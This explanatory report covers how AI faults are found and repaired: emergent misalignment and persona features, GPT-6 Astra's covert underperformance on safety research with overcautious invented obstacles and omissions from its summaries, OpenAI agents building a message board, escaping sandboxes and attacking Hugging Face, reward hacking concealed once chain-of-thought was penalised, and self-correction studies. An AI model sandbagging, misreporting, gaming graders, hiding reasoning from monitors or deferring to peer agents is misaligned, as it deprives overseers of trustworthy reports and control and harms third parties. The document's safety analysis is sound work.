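A language model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers. Researchers can often link a trait to a direction, meaning a pattern of change in those numbers. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions for character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts with only an ordinary-language description of the trait. It then generates responses with and without the trait, and the vector is the difference in average activity between the two groups.

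As a simplified example, suppose a model's activity consisted of two numbers. If they averaged (3, 1) in flattering answers and (1, 1) in ordinary ones, the persona vector for flattery would be the difference, (2, 0). A monitor could measure how far the current activity lies in that direction, much as an activation probe does. A repairer could subtract the vector, which would turn (3, 1) into (1, 1). Changing a model's activity in this way while it runs is called steering.

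Persona vectors start from a trait that someone has already named, but *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) started from an unexplained fault. Jan Betley and colleagues had found that training GPT-4o on insecure code also made it malicious in conversations unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang's team at OpenAI got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

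To find out what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a program that broke the model's activity into 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after the bad training, and ranked the features by how much their activity had increased. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 features and measured how misaligned its answers became, limiting the strength of the steering so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. They kept the ten features with the strongest effect.

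The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and that training it on bad advice strengthened them because malicious or sarcastic characters are more likely to give bad advice. The model then adopted the rest of the characters' behaviour too.

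This was a fairly easy case, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, could easily reproduce it, and could compare the model with a copy saved just before a short round of training. An engineer investigating an unfamiliar fault after months of mixed training would have none of these advantages.

### Correlation and cause

The activity of the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. That makes it a good detector for these models, but it doesn't show that the feature causes misalignment. The feature might, for instance, respond to malicious text the model has just written. Steering is better evidence of a cause because it changes only the feature. Turning the toxic persona up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better.

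Choosing features by how much they changed can still miss the important ones. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, chose them instead by an estimate of their effect on a particular answer:

δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the model's activity, ā is its average activity over many prompts, and g measures how the model's loss on the answer responds to small changes in activity. The loss is lower when the answer is more probable. If g · d is −0.5 and the feature is 2 units above its average, δ is 1. Resetting the feature to its average would then raise the loss by about 1, making the answer roughly 2.7 times less probable. A feature at its average scores zero, even if turning it up would have a large effect, because it can't have contributed to this answer.

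They calculated this score for 35 pairs of answers from a single model. Each pair contained one misaligned and one acceptable answer to the same prompt. They took the 100 features whose scores differed most within the pairs and tested each by steering. This set contained more features that affected misalignment than the set of 100 features whose activity had changed most. They still needed the steering test because the formula is a straight-line approximation and can be badly wrong when the true relationship is curved.

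The same feature also ranked first for a different fault, in which a model endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature, and in ordinary text it is most active on heated political argument. Suppressing it might therefore correct both faults, but it might also change how the model writes about politics.

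A correction can work without reversing the cause. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined features that became less active after the bad training. Turning some of them back up made the misaligned models behave well again, but turning many of them down in a healthy model did little to make it misaligned. OpenAI describes them as protective, unlike the toxic persona, which causes the fault. Seeing that a correction works therefore doesn't tell an engineer whether it removed a cause or added protection.

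When a feature drives the fault, something earlier made that feature more active, and training experiments provide evidence of what it was. Wang and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers in the same subjects, and only the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment. They also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, using a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model became increasingly misaligned, even though the grader supplied only a score and no examples of bad behaviour.

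### What steering removes and what it costs

The most successful steering in these studies used a feature that OpenAI calls the "assistant persona". This feature lost the most activity after the bad training, and in a normal conversation it is highly active where the assistant's reply begins. Turning it back up reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent. Steering with any of the other protective features made answers less coherent.

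Incoherence is a crude measure of the side effects of changing a feature, since an answer can be coherent but less useful. The model gives clear, neutral, practical advice when the assistant persona feature is turned up, and creative, whimsical answers when it is turned down. Keeping the feature high might be fine for an agent that handles invoices but frustrate someone who wants a poem.

Steering also doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so the fault returns when the steering stops. In that respect, it is closer to containment than to repair.

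### Filtering the training data

If bad examples cause the fault, the natural repair is to remove them. Wang and colleagues tested how many have to be removed by mixing good and bad examples in different proportions. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

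Later work suggests that the feature was detecting something real. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) also trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples, but added reminders of the bad ones to the test questions. In one experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting version of GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions and did as well on a standard test of truthfulness as before the training. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

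They did the same with insecure code mixed into ordinary helpful conversations. This time the reminder was an instruction to write the answer as a string in the programming language Python.

| Model | Usual questions, up to 90% insecure code | With the Python instruction, 20% insecure code | With the Python instruction, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | under 0.4% misaligned | 22.3% | 25.0% |
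| GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% misaligned | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% of the data removed only about a tenth of GPT-4o's misalignment under the Python instruction. Some remained even when insecure code made up just 5% of the data. A developer who filters out most of the bad examples may therefore still have a misaligned model that passes every standard test. Tests run after the data is cleaned should still include reminders of the suspect data.

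### Further training

A developer can also leave the bad training in place and train the model again on good examples. At first this looked easy. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, or a single ambiguous answer. Training it instead on 120 examples of good health advice reduced the score to 0.5%.

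Good health advice had largely stopped the model's broad malice, but it was less effective than secure code against the insecure coding that had led to it. After somewhat longer training, the model that had seen health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one that had seen secure code. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some had not returned to normal levels after 180 training steps.

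Dubiński and colleagues found a more serious problem when they gave models extra training on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Even after all 10,000, models could pass the usual tests and still become misaligned when a prompt contained reminders of code. The extra training had taught them to behave well in ordinary conversation, but it had not removed the bad behaviour in contexts that resembled the code they had learned it from.

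Changing the instructions during training has a similar weakness. In inoculation prompting, developers add a statement to the bad examples that makes the behaviour acceptable, such as that cheating on a coding task is allowed. The model then has less reason to learn that it is generally a bad character. This prevented misalignment on the usual questions, but the added statement could trigger it, as could harmless statements in a similar form and even ones with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller but remained when the model learned from its own outputs or from examples that included reasoning. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its production models.

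Dubiński and colleagues still consider all these corrections worthwhile, because they make misbehaviour less frequent even when the reminders are present. Training aimed directly at a fault can also carry over to new situations. Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and then tested them on 26 evaluations that differed from the training. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Rare serious cases remained, including some in which the model reasoned about the rules it had been given and then broke them.

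### Covert underperformance in GPT-6 Astra

In November 2026, OpenAI described a fault in GPT-6 Astra that it had detected, measured and, in an experiment, removed without finding the cause. The model was doing worse work on safety research without disclosing this. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese-language account, dates the discovery to 20 August. Staff had noticed Astra adding unnecessary prerequisites, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One researcher's project to evaluate sabotage by AI models was stuck for days, then progressed quickly after a switch to another model.

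OpenAI used pairs of coding tasks to test whether the subject of the work affected how much of it Astra completed. The code in each pair did the same thing, but the variable and function names, comments and documentation presented one version as safety research and the other as research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

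OpenAI then removed various runs from the comparison to see what accounted for the gap:

| Runs removed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| Open refusals | 5 points |
| Also runs whose chain of thought included a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also runs whose chain of thought included any ethical doubt, however brief | 0.75 points |

Ethical doubt was clearly associated with the drop. But OpenAI didn't assign doubt at random, and removing the runs that contained it also changed which tasks were left. Doubt may have caused the poor work, or something else about those tasks may have caused both.

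OpenAI's monitors mostly missed Astra's covert underperformance on safety research. According to the report, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do less in most of the sessions that staff had complained about. When OpenAI searched its employees' everyday use of Codex, it found an explicit decision to withhold help silently in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. These figures exclude cases where Astra didn't write the decision down.

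A monitor that reads one session at a time would struggle to detect this fault. Astra left 84% of the checklist unfinished even in the capabilities version, so an incomplete safety task looks much like an ordinary failure. The fault was visible mainly in the comparison between matched groups of tasks, which such a monitor can't make.

In one session, on an experiment in training models to evade monitors, Astra decided not to fix some code because the fix might help the experiment proceed, and didn't tell the researcher. In another session, it left a grader's reasoning out of an exported dataset and chose not to mention the omission in its summary. Инк, a Russian business publication, reports eight such examples, including one in which Astra left a source that described violence out of a safety evaluation.

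The search for a cause produced several leads. The gap was close to zero early in Astra's reinforcement learning and grew to 6 points as training went on. When OpenAI tested one of the graders used in that training, it favoured responses that quietly did less over those that openly refused or did the whole job. This is a plausible cause, but OpenAI could not confirm it.

A dataset used in another stage of training also looked suspicious. Training on it made models more likely to invent limits on their permissions and to stop work on safety grounds, but further experiments did not show that it could explain Astra's behaviour by itself. OpenAI then calculated how training on this dataset changed a model's weights and subtracted that change from the finished Astra's weights. The modified model completed more of the safety work, and the gap disappeared.

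The dataset may not have been the cause. As with the protective features, a correction can offset a fault that came from somewhere else. If the dataset taught general caution, removing that caution could hide the effect of a grader that rewarded covert withholding. OpenAI also notes that subtracting weights isn't a normal part of training, and considers the cause unresolved.

When OpenAI added an instruction to be careful, the gap grew by half, to roughly 9 points. This supports the idea that Astra was being overcautious, which OpenAI considers the simplest explanation. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was underperforming strategically, for example to hide its abilities or hold back safety research, but it could not rule out motives that Astra never wrote down.

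Researchers disagreed about how worrying this was. The OpenAI employee known as roon compared it to discomfort about training other models to misbehave, and didn't see malice in it. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of models, replied that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help. The two were partly answering different questions. Even if the caution was well meant, concealing it misled the researchers, who could have concluded that a method didn't work when Astra had just stopped trying.

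OpenAI is developing new evaluations and monitors for this behaviour and plans to adjust how it trains later models. Citing their system card, thezvi reports that the next versions, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

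## What happens when the loop applies the wrong repair?

A wrong repair can do more harm than no repair, because it changes the system and gives people a reason to stop looking for the fault. Suppose an invoice agent pays some invoices twice because it has lost its list of paid invoices, and the repairer responds by switching off retries. The double payments continue, failed payments never go through, and the incident log shows a completed repair.

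Repairs go wrong in at least four ways. They can remove a symptom but leave the cause, destroy or hide the evidence, respond to a false reading, or conflict with another automatic correction. People chose some of the repairs described below, but a program with the same information could easily have chosen them too.

### OpenAI's rebuilt package service

Many of OpenAI's research agents work in sandboxes without internet access. Until July 2026, they could still install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran on its own network. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how agents came to use this service to exchange messages. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. At first they could do this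 without breaking in, because OpenAI had given them shared credentials for the service.

Staff noticed parts of the problem several times before anyone understood it:

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No wider response |
| 27 June | Network scanning, which responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
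| 5 July | An outage, and signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory | Staff took the service offline and repaired it |
| 19 July | Unusual use of Artifactory's credentials | Staff began stopping the evaluation, and linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

The repair on 5 and 6 July was competent but limited. Staff revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known weakness, restricted what agents could request from the service and reported the vulnerability to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that rebuilding the service cleared the message board as a side effect. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

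Evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had set up a new message board and regained internet access. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

The main failure was in diagnosis. A weakness in Artifactory explained everything the leaders knew about, including the outage and the unauthorised administrator account. But a model that had learned to look for such weaknesses would have left the same evidence, and other staff had the information that could have distinguished the two explanations. The research model behind most of the attack had been in training while the first message board existed. Rebuilding the service did not change what the model had learned.

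OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its blog post it uses "should" instead of "could". "Should" seems right, because responders had identified the message board a week before the outage.

Verification also failed. OpenAI could have restarted a few agents on tasks that no model had ever solved, then read everything they wrote to the service over the next two days. The message board returned within about a day of the actual restart, so this trial would probably have exposed the problem. The repair would have passed a trial that only tested whether Artifactory stayed up.

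The published account of this repair comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, wrote an independent analysis of the incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

### Why the agents kept trying

After the incident, OpenAI looked for the causes in the reasoning and actions recorded during past training and evaluation runs. One cause was reward hacking. The agents were supposed to demonstrate hacking skills on test software, but they looked for the answers elsewhere. Training had rewarded similar behaviour, as when an agent asked to recreate a software library got access to the hidden original, copied it and received a high reward. Over a training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed their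 surroundings in forbidden ways more and more often.

Another cause was that some of the evaluation's tasks may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and those that used more reasoning were more likely to join the board.

Many agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the right answer. They continued because they had read online that the evaluation also checked how an agent found its answer, which meant cheating might not count. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, so the extra attacks gained them nothing.

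The agents also influenced one another. OpenAI believes that training models to work in teams taught them to look for collaborators even when OpenAI had not given them a way to communicate. One agent recognised that it was not authorised to run code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. Other agents refused to take part.

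None of these causes was a weakness in Artifactory, which supports critics' earlier charge against OpenAI's repairs. In July, thezvi discussed a different internal model, which had escaped its sandbox to post its results publicly. OpenAI had responded with better monitoring, new evaluations and training to help the model remember its instructions. He welcomed these measures but argued that they mostly caught the model's attempts without removing its motivation, and that a developer that keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb".

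The package-service repair fits that description well, because it closed particular routes while the agents kept looking for others. OpenAI later went further, stopping all training and use of the research model by 25 July. This was containment, but it applied to the model as well as the service.

OpenAI says it is also addressing the causes it found. It is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task and reward it for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also building training environments that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions and to keep to their original task when they come across exposed credentials or persuasive peers. However, it acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble this one.

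It can be hard to tell whether a repair has removed a fault or only suppressed its symptoms. OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by more than a factor of 100 when they attempted the same evaluation with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. This safeguard is very useful, but like steering, it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the tendency could return wherever someone runs the model without those instructions, as OpenAI did in July.

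### A penalty that hid the evidence

Training against a bad behaviour can also teach a model to conceal it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an example from a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to the model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results showing that the frequency of words associated with reward hacking fell by 61% over the course of training. But signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

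Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end. The number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the problem got worse.

An example with invented numbers shows why training can have this effect. Suppose passing a task earns 1 point, an honest attempt passes 40% of the time, and a shortcut always passes. The developer subtracts 0.8 points whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut.

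| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Attempts the task honestly | 0.4 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 0.2 |
| Takes a shortcut silently | 1.0 |

With the penalty, honest work earns more reward than an open shortcut, as the developer intended. But a silent shortcut earns the most, so training will reinforce it if the model ever tries it.

Google had some evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The repair failed at the acting stage because the penalty affected the wrong part of the model's output. Verification would also have failed if Google had relied only on the reasoning. Google found the problem by looking for shortcuts in the solutions themselves.

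An earlier OpenAI study, *CoT Monitoring*, found something similar. Researchers used GPT-4o to read a stronger model's chain of thought and flag reward hacking, then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. A little of this training made the agents more capable and better behaved, but too much taught them to hide their intentions while they continued to hack, so the early results were a poor guide to the later ones.

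OpenAI leaves a sample's reward unchanged when a monitor flags it during training, because lowering the reward would give the model a reason to write whatever avoids flags. Keeping flags out of the reward preserves the chain of thought as evidence. But an agent that cheated keeps its high reward even when flagged, so training reinforces the cheating until someone fixes the task or the grader.

Fixing the task is often the better repair, because a shortcut that no longer works earns no reward, whether or not the model mentions it. OpenAI reports patching the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes a similar policy from Google, which uses its monitors' findings to strengthen training environments but avoids training directly against the monitors or using their outputs as a training signal.

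Some pressure to hide misbehavior may remain even under these policies. If developers abandon runs with many flags and continue runs with few, they will tend to keep models that misbehave less or hide it better. This pressure should be much weaker than the pressure from penalizing every flagged sample, because it acts on a few whole runs instead of millions of individual answers.

Leaving the reasoning alone doesn't guarantee that it will be honest, either. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models that learned to hack their tests while writing in their chain of thought that they were solving the actual problem. This happened when the researchers added a common penalty, not aimed at reward hacking, for drifting too far from the model's original behaviour.

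In the runs that OpenAI examined during the Hugging Face investigation, models sometimes tried to erase or alter records so that automated graders would not notice their cheating. None of the attempts OpenAI found changed the logs that its graders and monitors read, and the models described the deception openly in their chain of thought. If a penalty had trained them to leave out those descriptions, OpenAI would have had much less evidence.

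### The workaround that hid a deeper bug

A repair to ordinary software can also hide evidence. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three bugs that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and early September of that year.

One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer conversations. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed its traffic then raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. A second bug, introduced on 25 August, occasionally made models put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

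The third bug had a longer history. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a token, a word or part of a word, from a list of probabilities. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token from the list. Engineers added a workaround and later traced the problem to different parts of the program calculating probabilities with different precision.

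Suppose one part of a program gives the best token a probability of 0.501, but another part rounds it to 0.500. If the program then keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.501, it throws away the best one.

In late August 2025, engineers corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. But the program also used a fast approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and under certain conditions this method returned completely wrong results. The workaround had been masking that bug since December, so removing it exposed the bug to users.

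The diagnosis was correct but incomplete, as if it had found only one of two simultaneous faults. Before removing the workaround, Anthropic could have compared the approximate method with an exact one across the full range of server settings. This would not have been easy, because the bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. Anthropic eventually switched to the exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

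Detection was also slow. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so users' reports seemed inconsistent. Anthropic's standard evaluations didn't show the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

The overlap between the three bugs made repairs harder to judge. Anthropic rolled back the change behind the foreign characters on 2 September, while the other two bugs were still active. Complaints could therefore continue after a correct repair, and an automatic repairer that monitored only the total number of complaints might have reversed that repair. Anthropic's planned improvements included using more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on the systems that serve users.

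### The Boeing 737 MAX

In both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, an automatic system called MCAS responded to a danger that did not exist. MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, which causes the wings to lose lift. The aircraft had two of these angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its final report that the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high. A repair shop had miscalibrated it, and mechanics had installed it the day before the crash. The investigators could not establish that anyone had tested the installation properly.

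MCAS responded to the false reading by adjusting the tail to lower the nose. The pilots countered it with switches on their control columns, but MCAS activated again five seconds after they stopped. It did this more than 20 times. Lowering the nose did not fix the sensor error, so the reading could stay high even as the aircraft descended.

The crew of the previous flight had met the same fault and landed safely after switching off the electric motor that moves the tail. But they didn't record this in the maintenance log, or the stall warning that had continued through the flight. They reported only problems with the speed and altitude readings and a warning light. Mechanics flushed the lines that feed air to the instruments and cleaned an electrical connector, and their tests then passed. These repairs addressed the symptoms in the log but left the bad sensor on the aircraft.

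After the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to add instructions to their flight manuals for switching off the tail motor. Boeing began changing the software, but the aircraft kept flying with the old version.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing 157 people. Ethiopia's accident investigators reported that its left angle-of-attack sensor had jumped to about 75 degrees while the right read about 15. The pilots switched off the motor that moves the tail, but they could not move the tail by hand at that speed. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

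The failure began with detection, because MCAS relied on one sensor's reading. Comparing it with the second sensor's reading would have caught the error on both flights. Boeing had designed a warning for when the sensors disagreed, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought.

With two sensors, the system can detect this fault but can't isolate it, because a 21-degree disagreement doesn't show which sensor is wrong. The system shouldn't choose between them automatically. In the redesign the FAA approved in 2020, the software compares the sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS can also activate only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can't push the nose down further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the column.

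### The Amazon Web Services outage

Automated correctors can also cause a failure even when each one follows its rules. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, had a major outage on 19 and 20 October 2025. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* traces the outage to two copies of a program that kept internet addresses up to date.

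DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. To reach it, a program looks up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the numerical address of a machine to contact. These machines change constantly, so one automated process regularly writes a new plan listing which addresses to use. A second process, the DNS Enactor, puts the plans into effect. AWS ran three copies of it so that updates would continue if one failed.

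Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks that the plan is newer than the current one. After finishing, the Enactor deletes much older plans. On 19 October, one Enactor was unusually slow. The plan numbers in this table are invented, but the order of events follows AWS's account.

| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Address record for DynamoDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 100 is newer, then gets delayed | Idle | Plan 99 |
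| 2 | Still delayed | Applies plan 150 | Plan 150 |
| 3 | Applies plan 100, relying on its earlier check | Begins deleting old plans | Plan 100 |
| 4 | Finished | Deletes plan 100 because it is much older than plan 150 | Empty |

Engineers call this a race condition because the result depends on which process acts first. The slow Enactor's check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time the Enactor acted. The fast Enactor then deleted a plan that it treated as unused.

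Programs looking for DynamoDB now got no address. The automation could not repair the damage, because deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from applying a new plan. The outage began at 11:48 pm Pacific time. Engineers identified the DNS problem 50 minutes later and restored the records by hand at 2:25 am.

Other automated systems then prolonged the disruption. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the server management system tried to reconnect to all of them at once. There was so much work that tasks expired before finishing, and the system queued them again. Engineers had no established procedure for this, so they limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

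Later that morning, automatic health checks began testing new servers before their network settings had reached them. Healthy servers failed the checks, so the automation removed them from service, then restored them when they passed a later check. This was another correction based on a false reading, and it reduced capacity when AWS badly needed it. Engineers turned off the automatic removal at 9:36 am, and connections recovered.

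In the original failure, the automation went wrong when it acted. Both Enactors had valid plans, but neither checked the current state at the moment it made a change. The slow Enactor should have compared plan numbers again in the same indivisible operation that updated the record. The clean-up process should have refused to delete an active plan. A simpler safeguard would have been to reject any change that left a running service with no addresses, whatever the cause.

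AWS turned off this DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans. It also decided to limit how much capacity the health checks can remove at once. Even when nobody knows which reading is false, this limit gives people time to step in before the automation removes too much capacity.

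## Can an AI system correct its own mistakes?

AI systems correct their own mistakes much more reliably when something outside the model, such as a failed test, reveals the mistake. Without such evidence, a model that reviews its answers corrects some wrong ones but also changes some right ones to wrong, and a model that is already accurate can introduce more errors than it fixes. Training has made models better at recovering from errors while they work, but they still tend to overrate their finished work.

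### Noticing, locating and correcting

To correct itself, a model has to notice that its answer is wrong, locate the error and produce a better answer. These three tasks match the jobs of the monitor, the diagnoser and the repairer. An experiment that only checks whether the final answer improved doesn't show which task the model did badly.

Researchers can test separately whether a model can notice, locate and correct its mistakes. To test noticing, they can show it a mixture of its right and wrong answers and ask which are wrong. To test locating, they can tell it that an answer is wrong and ask for the first bad step. To test correcting, they can give it the true location of the error and check whether its new answer is right.

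In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tried to measure all three in older models, using 346 errors that three models made on school maths problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong, but corrected only 27% when asked to check its work. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% but corrected 29%. A model can correct an error without recognising it, because working through the problem again sometimes produces the right answer.

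Li tested error detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%. The hints about where each error was also came from the model being tested, so they could be wrong. With these hints, GPT-3.5's correction rate fell to 15% and Claude's to 13%. DeepSeek corrected 8 of its 30 errors with hints and 5 without, which contradicts Li's conclusion that hints hurt every model. Hints giving the true locations might have helped all three models.

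Models have trouble locating their own errors. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that in an ordinary chain of thought, they tend to place an error later than it occurred. Diagnosers similarly tend to blame too late a step in an agent's run. A model that goes back to that later point keeps the original error and builds on it again. Models located their errors more accurately when they reasoned in separate, clearly marked steps.

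Producing a better answer is hard too. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) examined what happened when models changed an answer after reviewing it or debating it with copies of themselves. Between 53% and 94% of the new answers were wrong, depending on the model and the questions. In nearly all these cases the old answer had also been wrong, so the change usually did no harm, but a changed answer is poor evidence that the model has corrected a mistake. Most of the models worked without extended reasoning, and newer reasoning models might do better.

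### A second look without new evidence

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to review their reasoning without outside feedback and found that accuracy often fell. Some earlier experiments had looked more promising because researchers had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, which prevented it from changing a right answer to a wrong one.

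Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for this risk. Suppose a model is right on a share A of questions. When it revises, it corrects a share R of its wrong answers and spoils a share H of its right ones. Its accuracy then changes by

(1 − A)R − AH

Revision improves accuracy only if the model's initial accuracy, A, is below R / (R + H), where R is the share of wrong answers it corrects and H is the share of right answers it makes wrong. If R is 40% and H is 5%, the break-even accuracy is about 89%. A model that starts at 50% gains 17.5 percentage points, but one that starts at 95% loses 2.75 because it has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones that revision could make wrong.

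Two of the 29 open models that Zhang tested show the effect in real data:

| | Llama 3.1 8B, school maths | Llama 3.1 70B, reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Right answers spoiled | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Net change | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The larger model changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but it still lost accuracy overall. Revising every answer reduced accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Zhang also compared five ways of asking for a revision on the reading questions. All five reduced average accuracy, and the more forcefully worded requests reduced it more than a neutral one.

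A designer can try to have a model revise only the answers that look doubtful. Zhang trained small programs to pick out these answers using signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. With Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, revising every answer cut accuracy from 81% to 72%, while revising selectively raised it to 86%. But with another model on questions about cause and effect, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56% to 84%, and the selection program prevented the entire gain. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records don't show whether the programs were always tested on new questions.

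### Correcting one's own errors and other people's

Developers can also train models to correct themselves. In 2024, Aviral Kumar and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, rewarding a model when its second attempt improved on its first. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length, often correct themselves as they work.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, investigated what such training changes by putting the same error, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message has the knowledge to correct its own reply but doesn't use it.

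Tsui calls this gap a blind spot and defines it as the percentage by which a model's success rate is lower on its own errors than on the user's. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%, which is about the average for the 14 open models without reasoning training. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41%. Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some recovered more often from their own errors than from the user's.

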